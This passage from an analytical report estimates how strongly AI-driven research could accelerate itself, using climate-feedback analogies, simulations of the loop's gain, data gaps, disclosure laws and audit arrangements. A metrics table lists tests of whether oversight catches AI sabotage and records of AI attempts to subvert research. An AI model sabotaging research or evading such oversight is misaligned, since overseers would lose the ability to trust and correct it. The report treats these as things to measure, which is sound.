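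The bell curve is the other questionable assumption, because it always assigns some probability to gains near and above 1. If we knew that a gain could not exceed 0.8, the factor could not exceed 5. Roe and Baker also tried a distribution without an extreme tail. Narrowing the spread of the feedback estimates still hardly changed the chance of warming just above the usual range, although the far tail does depend on the choice of distribution. Climate scientists can dismiss gains above 1 as unphysical, but nobody has a comparable reason to dismiss them for AI research.

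In 2020 Steven Sherwood and colleagues narrowed the range by combining studies of individual feedbacks with records of warming since the 19th century and evidence about climates in the distant past. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had given a likely range of 1.5–4.5°C in 2013. Sherwood's team put the middle two-thirds of the probability at 2.6–3.9°C, or 2.3–4.5°C after allowing for other reasonable assumptions. The historical and ancient records helped because they show the climate's total response to a push, so their errors differ from those in studies of clouds or water vapour.

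Combining independent estimates of a loop's gain narrows the range for the amplification factor most at its upper end. Two independent estimates of 0.6, each with a standard deviation of 0.15, combine into one with a standard deviation of 0.106. That lowers the upper end of the factor's 95 percent range from 9.4 to 5.2. If both estimates come from the same data, the second adds little or nothing.

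### One input changes the answer for AI research

The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues implies a gain of about 0.59 for the AI research loop. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If we keep every other input and change only this one, then

gain = 0.59 × ln(yearly growth) / ln 3.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Loop gain | Long-run amplification factor |
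|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 0.59 | 2.4 |
| 6 times | 1.6 | 0.95 | About 22 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 1.23 | No limit |

The gain passes 1 when efficiency grows about 6.5-fold a year. Close to that point, even small differences in the inputs matter. The calibration's 9 percent more research effort per index point is a compounded rate, but the formula strictly requires the continuous rate, 8.7 percent. Using 8.7 lowers the gain in the middle row only from 0.95 to 0.92, but lowers the factor from about 22 to 12.

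The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 on how well they predicted standard collections of text. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval alone gives gains between 0.32 and 0.89, and so amplification factors between about 1.5 and 9. The estimate covers only pretraining, not later improvements such as teaching a model to reason step by step.

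The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which uses test scores instead of text prediction. It measures how capability rises with compute within three families of Meta's Llama models, each with a single training recipe, and attributes any further improvement at the frontier to better algorithms. The three families give efficiency growth of about 4, 5 and 20 times a year, and their confidence intervals range from 1 to 50. The scores include some benefits of post-training, the stages after pretraining, but there is little public data on how much compute those stages use.

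The tenfold figure is researcher Anson Ho's personal best guess for all stages of training. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho gives an 80 percent range of 2 to 50 times a year, which would put the gain between 0.37 and 2.1, and suggests that his guess could easily change.

So the three figures measure different things. The tenfold figure is closest to what we need for the loop, because the AI systems that help with research have been through every stage of training, but it has the least evidence behind it. The figures also aren't independent, since Ho worked on all of them.

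A higher growth rate for efficiency may also require a different measure of effort. The calibration includes only staff and chips, but Ho thinks better data could explain most of the progress, and the leading companies spend billions of dollars on data. If total effort including data grew fivefold a year instead of threefold, tenfold growth in efficiency would imply a gain of 0.84, not 1.23.

Part of the measured progress may also come from scaling up, because some methods help more in larger training runs. Ho calculates from the results of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that efficiency improved about 2.2-fold a year at 10²³ operations, which would give a gain of 0.43. Davidson agrees that this weakens the loop but expects the effect to be small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months and training runs don't grow much in that time (*Do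 scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, 2026). This is a good reason to trust companies' own figures more than comparisons across a decade, though Davidson is guessing how companies measure progress.

Some published rates don't belong in this calculation. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. Putting 60 into the formula gives a gain of 2.2. But developers can reach an existing level with little compute by training a small model on a larger model's output, which doesn't help them build a model better than any that exists.

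The loop is therefore well below the threshold at the lowest of the three growth rates in the table, just below it at sixfold growth, and above it at tenfold growth. The true gain could still be below 1 in all three cases. Cunningham and colleagues think their figure for AI's effect on research effort is too high, and halving it would lower the gain at tenfold growth to 0.61.

### Turning ranges into a result

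An analyst can express all this uncertainty at once by giving each link a range instead of a single value. The ranges below are rough judgements for illustration. A serious estimate would use structured expert judgement wherever measurements are missing.

| Link | Central value | 90% range | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to research | 1 | 0.4–2.5 | Efficiency may grow 1.6 to 16 times a year |
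| Response of research effort to capability | 0.09 | 0.045–0.18 | Staff may overstate AI's help, but recent models may help more than earlier ones |
| Response of capability to efficiency | 6.5 | 5–8.5 | Uncertain slope between compute and test scores |

A simulation draws one value from each range, multiplies the three to get a gain, converts the gain to a factor, and repeats this thousands of times. Errors in these links are more naturally "a factor of two either way" than "plus or minus 0.5", so the bell curve should apply to the logarithm of each value. If the errors are independent, the results are:

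| Quantile | Loop gain | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.23 | 1.3 |
| 25% | 0.36 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 2.4 |
| 75% | 0.95 | 19 |
| 90% | 1.46 | No limit |

The probability that the gain exceeds 1 is 23 percent. Anyone who publishes an estimate should report that probability next to the quantiles, since readers can't infer it from the median amplification factor of 2.4 alone.

The third thing to report is which input contributes most to the uncertainty. In this example, the return to research accounts for about 60 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the gain, the response of effort for 35 percent, and the response of capability for 5 percent. If researchers learned that the return was exactly 1, the probability of a gain above 1 would fall from 23 to 12 percent. If it was instead 1.63, as sixfold growth implies, the probability would rise to 46 percent. Learning that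 the response of capability was exactly 6.5 would lower the probability only from 23 to 22 percent.

The largest input does not always contribute the most uncertainty. In one set of climate models that Roe and Baker used, water vapour and the related change in temperature with height contributed 0.42 to the gain, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Clouds contributed 0.17, but their standard deviation was 0.11, which made them the largest source of uncertainty.

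### Errors that move together

Errors in the estimates of different feedbacks are often correlated, although independent errors are easier to simulate. For example, climate models with a higher value for the water vapour feedback tend to have a lower value for the feedback from the change in temperature with height. Climate modellers therefore combine the two into one feedback, because treating them as independent would exaggerate the uncertainty in their sum.

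The links in the AI research loop are similarly connected. If the slope between compute and capability is flatter than we thought, extra compute explains less of the past improvement and better algorithms must explain more. A lower estimate of the response of capability therefore comes with a higher estimate of the return to research. For the Llama families, multiplying each family's rate of efficiency growth by its own slope gives products from 0.26 to 0.40 on the paper's scale. Multiplying one family's rate by another's slope widens the range to 0.16–0.67.

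The sixfold row in the earlier table mixes sources in this way. Its growth rate comes from slopes within the Llama families, but its 6.5 comes from a regression across models with many different recipes. If the regression slope is steeper because it includes some algorithmic progress as well as the effect of compute, the gain of 0.95 counts that progress twice.

The speed-up inside AI companies connects another pair of errors. If AI added less labour than staff report, something else must have made research more productive to explain the same progress. A correlation of −0.5 between the errors in the first two links would lower the probability of a gain above 1 from 23 to 15 percent.

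Errors in the capability scores affect several links at once. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the Bayesian model used to calculate the company's capability index, which gives a range of plausible scores for each AI model. A simulation can draw a complete set of scores from such a Bayesian model and recalculate every link from that set, which keeps the errors in different links correlated.

### More than one model

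All of the results so far assume that the three-link formula is right. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of their statistical model by how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. Several versions with different assumptions about how algorithms improve did almost as well as the one they chose. When models predict about equally well, the uncertainty in an estimate should reflect the differences between their results as well as the uncertainty within each model.

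One alternative model of the AI research loop treats labour and chips as poor substitutes, so extra AI researchers soon run short of chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* goes further and assumes that compute drives algorithmic progress, which rules out an explosion through software alone. Suppose an analyst gives the three-link model a weight of 60 percent, the model with scarce chips 25 percent, and the compute-driven model 15 percent. If the analyst estimates the probability of a gain above 1 under these models at 23, 5 and 0 percent respectively, the combined probability is about 15 percent. The analyst should also publish the separate results, because readers may reasonably choose other weights.

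Past data can help set the weights. To find out whether AI capabilities had accelerated, Epoch AI fitted several candidate curves and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. This is a fairer test than comparing how closely the curves match the data they were fitted to, since a flexible curve can fit almost anything. But the test is still a weak guide to what happens near a threshold that AI may never have crossed.

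### Updating and checking

New evidence should change the estimate more when it fits one possibility much better than another. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* presents a method that, in simulated data, could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of the cases where nothing had changed. Suppose we think there is a 20 percent chance that the pace has doubled, and the alarm goes off. Even if the method catches every real doubling, the chance rises only to 40 percent.

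Evidence that fits a strong loop and a weak one equally well should not change the estimate of the loop's strength. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. Its finding that progress had roughly doubled should still raise the estimate, but by less than if AI were the only possible cause.

New data may also affect only one part of the calculation. OpenAI published a curve of its pretraining loss, which measures how well its models predict text, and then in December 2026 Kaplan published one for Anthropic. Together with figures for training compute, such curves could narrow the estimate of progress in pretraining. They would do little to narrow the estimate for post-training, because the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

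Forecasters can't observe the gain directly, so they have to check their estimates of it by testing related predictions. Each draw in a simulation can also produce a prediction for next year's capability scores. If forecasters publish 90 percent ranges for many such scores in advance and only 60 percent of those ranges contain the true value, their ranges for the gain are probably too narrow as well.

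Forecasters can also test a method on past data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extends a straight line from the scores available at the start of September 2024 and finds that it slightly underestimates the following year's scores. That cutoff, just before the first reasoning models, was chosen to make the test hard. But even a perfect forecast of scores would not confirm the gain, because heavy spending can produce the same scores as a strong loop. Forecasters should therefore also predict the links in the loop, such as how much more research a team will complete with the next model, and record those predictions before the team gets the model.

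## What data would help, and who holds them?

The most useful missing number is the share of their research budgets that AI companies spend on running AI systems as researchers. Only the companies know it, and no law requires them to report it. They also hold much of the missing data on other feedback loops. Online platforms, employers and statistical agencies hold most of the rest.

### Which numbers would narrow the estimate most

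We can use the earlier simulation, which gave each of the three links a range, to rank the missing data for the AI research loop. The simulation's central gain was 0.59, with a 90 percent range of about 0.18 to 1.9. The table shows how that 90 percent range would change if better data halved the uncertainty in one link.

| Better data on | 90% range for the gain |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.18–1.9 |
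| Response of capability to efficiency | 0.19–1.9 |
| Response of research effort to capability | 0.21–1.6 |
| Return to research | 0.25–1.4 |
| Return to research and response of effort | 0.31–1.1 |

Better data on any single link would still leave the estimated strength of the loop ranging from well below 1 to well above it. It is therefore best to start with data that improve the estimates of two links at once, such as figures on research spending.

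### Spending, training compute and AI's discoveries

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of research effort as the average growth in staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, weighted by each one's share of spending. They found rough estimates for the first two but no data on the third. OpenAI said that internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold as a share of its research compute, but this implies only that the share began at 1 percent or less, and it could now be 5 percent or 50 percent.

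Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples in a year while staff double, compute for experiments triples and compute for running AI researchers grows tenfold. In the first column below, staff take 40 percent of the budget, experiments 55 percent and AI researchers 5 percent. In the second, the shares are 20, 30 and 50 percent.

| | AI researchers take 5% of spending | AI researchers take 50% |
|---|---|---|
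| Growth in research effort | 2.7 times | 5 times |
| Return to research | 1.10 | 0.68 |
| Response of effort to capability | 0.0075–0.015 | 0.075–0.15 |
| Loop gain | 0.05–0.11 | 0.33–0.66 |

A higher share means that effort grew faster, which lowers the return to research, but it also means that better models add more to effort, and this second effect is much larger. All of this assumes that companies spend their money where it achieves most. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, since published by Anthropic, gives figures on how the company divides its compute, so some disclosure of this kind is possible.

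Training compute since 2024 comes next, because without it nobody can tell how much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. The calculation uses growth rates, so companies could report those without revealing any totals. For example, a gain of 5 index points over the previous model corresponds to about 2.2 times as much effective compute. If the company reports that training took 1.5 times as much actual compute, efficiency must have risen about 1.4-fold. The reported compute should include post-training.

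Cunningham and colleagues also want staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers and junior from senior staff, because total headcount includes people who do no research. Alternatively, a company could publish its total research spending and an index of the prices it pays. Suppose compute makes up 60 percent of the research budget and wages make up the rest. If spending tripled while chips became 30 percent cheaper and wages rose 20 percent, research effort grew about 3.5-fold.

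Their third main request is for direct measures of AI's contribution, such as its share of technical advances. If that share rises from 30 to 40 percent while people discover as much as before, total discovery rises by 17 percent. Over three index points, that is about 5 percent per point.

Counting advances is hard because they differ in value. If AI finds 90 improvements worth 0.1 percent each and people find ten worth 5 percent each, AI's share is 90 percent by number but 15 percent by value. Many advances also have mixed origins, for instance when a researcher has the idea and an agent does everything else. Cunningham and colleagues cite a narrower measure, Anthropic's comparison of research decisions by people and by Claude, in which Mythos Preview did better than the human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. This comparison doesn't require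 assigning credit for advances, but it covers only one part of research.

### Experiments with labour and compute

A company could measure the links more directly by experimenting on its own teams. Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial that measures the benefit of extra capability. Developers have refused to join trials that required them to do some tasks without AI, but they would give up less in a trial that randomly assigned them either the newest model or its predecessor. That comparison is also closer to what the loop calculation needs.

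The two models would have to be far enough apart on the index, because a smaller gap requires many more tasks. Suppose the times for similar tasks typically differ by a factor of about two, and researchers want to distinguish a gain of 9 percent per index point from one of 15 percent. They would need about 1,800 tasks for each model if the models were one point apart, but only about 70 if they were five points apart.

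Another proposed experiment would give teams randomised amounts of labour and compute to test whether more researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates support opposite answers. Cunningham and colleagues call the experiment expensive but give no figure.

A company could measure how much compute matters by moving chips between teams, and this might slow research only slightly. If labour and chips matter equally, moving half of one group's chips to another group of the same size lowers total output by only about 3.4 percent while the experiment lasts. Having too few teams is a bigger problem. If the output of equally equipped teams typically differs by a factor of about 1.6, a trial with 20 teams would estimate the elasticity of output with respect to compute, which is 0.5 in this example, only to within about 0.4 either way.

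The trial would also have to change the amount of labour a lot. With chips held fixed and both inputs equally important at the start, research effort would rise as follows:

| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the researchers | Ten times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 1.46 times | 4.3 times |

Doubling the size of a team hardly distinguishes a severe shortage of chips from a mild one. A tenfold increase would, but no company will hire that many people for an experiment.

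This is a good reason to use AI labour, which Cunningham and colleagues suggest as a cheaper substitute. A company can run ten times as many AI researchers for a week and then stop. *TasteVal* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which Claude Opus 5.0 acted as a researcher at three levels of reasoning effort. A fourth version had to keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) or the current experiment had finished. The more it wrote, the more training compute its improvements saved. To learn how well thinking replaces experiments, researchers would also have to vary the compute available for experiments. AI labour may also need a different amount of compute than human labour does.

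The easiest substitute is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The last answer would show how much teams lose by duplicating work or waiting for results. But the table suggests that doubling the researchers is too small a change to ask about, because a manager would have to distinguish 33 percent more progress from 46 percent. Asking about ten times the researchers would help. METR has also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated survey answers about AI and productivity, so managers should give ranges that someone later checks.

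### Fourteen ways to track automated research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics and rates how easy each is to collect and how sensitive the information is. It recommends that companies, governments and third parties, such as non-profit research organisations, focus on the more neglected metrics.

| Metric | Ease of collection | Sensitivity | Who should act |
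|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI's scores on research tasks | High | Low | Companies |
| 2. The same tasks done by people, AI and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate | Companies |
| 3. Tests of whether oversight catches sabotage | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | No specific request |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate | No specific request |
| 5. Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | No specific request |
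| 6. Staff views on AI and productivity | High | Low | Companies, with surveys from third parties |
| 7. AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High | Companies and governments, with surveys from third parties |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate | Companies, with software from third parties |
| 9. Defects in AI's research output | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Companies |
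| 10. Attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Companies and governments |
| 11. Number and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Companies, with estimates from third parties |
| 12. How companies divide their compute | Moderate to high | High | Companies and governments, with estimates from third parties |
| 13. Compute's share of research spending | High | Moderate | Companies and governments |
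| 14. What AI may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Companies |

Governments' task would be to set up confidential reporting, possibly with industry totals.

Metrics 5, 6, 11, 12 and 13 are the most useful for estimating the loop's gain. Many of the others concern oversight, such as whether people still catch AI's mistakes. Metric 5, the growth in algorithmic efficiency, is half of the calculation of the return to research, so for our purpose it deserves a higher priority than the lack of a specific request for it suggests.

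Some of these numbers would be easy to misread on their own. If a company spends $60 million on compute and $40 million on staff, halving the price of chips lowers compute's share of spending from 60 to 43 percent, even though AI does as much of the work as before. Chan and colleagues suggest combining this share with data on how compute is divided between AI systems that do research and larger training runs. Headcount may stay high or even rise until automation is nearly complete, because the remaining human work becomes more valuable.

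Chan and colleagues also warn that many of the metrics detect automation only after it has happened. AI could do almost all research tasks without speeding up progress much, because the work would still have to wait for people to set the direction. Automating that last task might speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

### Data on the other loops

To estimate the strength of the investment loop, we need to know how better models change a company's cost of raising money. AI companies and their lenders could compare loan terms and share prices shortly before and after major releases.

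To measure the loops through jobs and output, researchers need data linking firms' AI use to their sales and payroll. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three years, which implies about 0.6 percent less labour. These are expectations, and executives may not know how much their staff use AI.

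Surveys linked to official records are better evidence. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers about chatbots in 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect on either. Statistical agencies elsewhere could do the same with more recent data. The US Census Bureau, for example, regularly asks firms about AI and holds payroll and revenue records. To measure the unknown last link in the layoff spiral, researchers could check whether firms that lost a large foreign market then automated more than similar firms that kept theirs.

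Platform data are easier to request in Europe than elsewhere. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires designated platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users to share internal data with approved researchers who study systemic risks, such as effects on elections. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025. Researchers apply to a national regulator and must be independent of commercial interests and able to protect the data. Platforms can object if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken security. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

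Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act doesn't let researchers run their own experiments on feeds, but the Commission's examples of data they can request include the results of platforms' own tests. Tests that covered a whole country would be the most useful, because publishers and the ranking system had a chance to respond. Article 40 covers a chatbot only if the Commission designates the service.

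The AI-written share of training data is harder to measure, because even the developer may not know it. A developer can count the text it generated for training, but it needs a detector to estimate how much AI-written text came from the web. Outsiders can start with models whose training data is public, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2. Other developers may filter their data quite differently, so the results may not apply to their models.

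Incident counts should be divided by a measure of use, since total harm can rise while each conversation or run gets safer. OpenAI published such a rate in October 2025, when it estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. For agents, the best denominator is the number of monitored runs. Otherwise, a company that monitors twice as many runs will seem to have twice as many incidents.

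### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. As Chan and colleagues note, large developers must describe how they manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 2027, the state will publish anonymised summaries of incidents. The law doesn't require companies to report how much their models speed up research, or how many runs an incident count covers.

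The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 at or below that threshold. A fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in two years with about 10²⁵.

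Starting in January 2027, New York's law will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. This will improve our data on when incidents happen more than our knowledge of the research loop.

The EU's AI Act requires the most disclosure about training. Developers of general-purpose models must record the training compute and give the figure to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also publish a summary of their training data. The official template includes questions about AI-generated data and the models that produced it, but not about its share of the total. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

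The two most useful numbers for measuring the research loop are the growth of training compute and the share of research spending that goes to AI researchers. EU regulators can obtain the first, but none of the three laws requires companies to report the second.

### Reasons for secrecy, good and bad

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding information: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. Disclosures that help rivals catch up are also a safety concern, because they could strengthen the competition loop. But rivals would gain much more from a method for training models more cheaply than from learning that AI researchers take 20 percent of a budget. Publishing figures a year late would protect companies further, though figures for links that change within months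 would be out of date by then.

Privacy matters most for data on individuals. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI could classify what researchers do on their screens. This would give much better data than a survey, but it would also let managers monitor their staff all day. A third party could instead collect the records and give the company only averages for large groups. Logs of chatbot conversations need stricter protection, since removing names may not hide who wrote them.

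Metrics also become less reliable once decisions depend on them. Chan and colleagues point out that a company might understate automation because it fears government intervention. If a rule applied once AI made half of all technical advances, a company could credit each advance to the person who instructed the AI. It could also relabel compute used to run AI researchers as compute for experiments. Inspectors can make such misreporting harder by cross-checking records, for example by comparing reported spending with audited accounts and a random sample of jobs run on the company's computers.

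### Who should see the figures?

Publishing the data lets anyone repeat a calculation with different assumptions. METR noted in July 2026 that AI companies had recently published a lot of useful data on automated research and could publish much more. But when release is voluntary, companies choose what to publish, so they have reason to advertise good results and can leave out weak ones.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify, and the methods for measuring loss-of-control risk are not settled. Both problems also apply to measuring loop gains. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic can range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, so a published conclusion is much less useful without its data.

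Confidential reporting to a government suits figures that would help rivals if published. A government can also require every company to use the same definitions, which is rare in voluntary reports. But outsiders can't check the government's conclusions, and the government needs staff who can interpret the numbers. California exempts companies' reports on incidents and internal use from its public records law, so researchers will have to rely on what the state chooses to summarise.

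Industry totals protect companies' data less well when there are few companies. With only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. Totals and averages can also hide the most important case. If four companies have a loop gain of 0.3 and a fifth has 1.3, the average is only 0.5. A regulator could avoid this by also publishing how many companies are above 1.

Outside auditors can see detailed records and publish conclusions, so their value depends on the terms of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but did neither. For the later assessment of research speed, METR had much wider access and the right to disclose whether its findings depended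 on redacted evidence, and they largely did.

Anthropic has since begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. It has also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Companies can still choose their auditors and end the arrangement under a pledge, so it is weaker than a legal duty.

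For the research loop, the best arrangement is probably for companies to publish spending shares and the growth of training compute, auditors to check these against internal records, and regulators to receive the underlying totals. Auditors could also calculate the gain under several sets of assumptions and publish all the results, which would partly answer Cotra's objection. None of the first steps in the table below requires a new law.

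| Loop | Missing quantity | Holder | Main obstacle | Feasible first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Spending share of AI researchers, and growth in training compute | AI companies | Trade secrets and help to rivals | Publish both as ratios that an auditor has checked |
| Revenue and investment | How funding responds to better models | AI companies, lenders and investors | Confidential contracts | Compare loan terms and chip orders before and after major releases |
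| Chip technology and robots | Time per cycle, and AI's share of the work | Chip designers and manufacturers | Trade secrets | Publish construction times and the share of outside funding |
| Jobs and spending | How much firms automate when sales fall | Employers and statistical agencies | Privacy | Link existing surveys of AI use to payroll and sales records |
| Competition | Length of testing before each release | AI companies and outside testers | Companies can redefine "testing" | State the start and end dates of each test with every release |
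| Recommendation systems | Response to a change in everyone's feed | Online platforms | Privacy and trade secrets | Request results of past country-wide tests under Article 40 |
| Chatbots and users | How beliefs change over months of use | Chatbot companies and users | Privacy | Ask volunteers to share their logs and answer repeated surveys |
| Model-written text | AI-written share of training data | AI companies | Detectors make mistakes | Test openly published training data |
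| Incidents and rules | Incidents per million monitored runs | AI companies and regulators | Companies may look less hard | Publish the number of monitored runs with every incident count |
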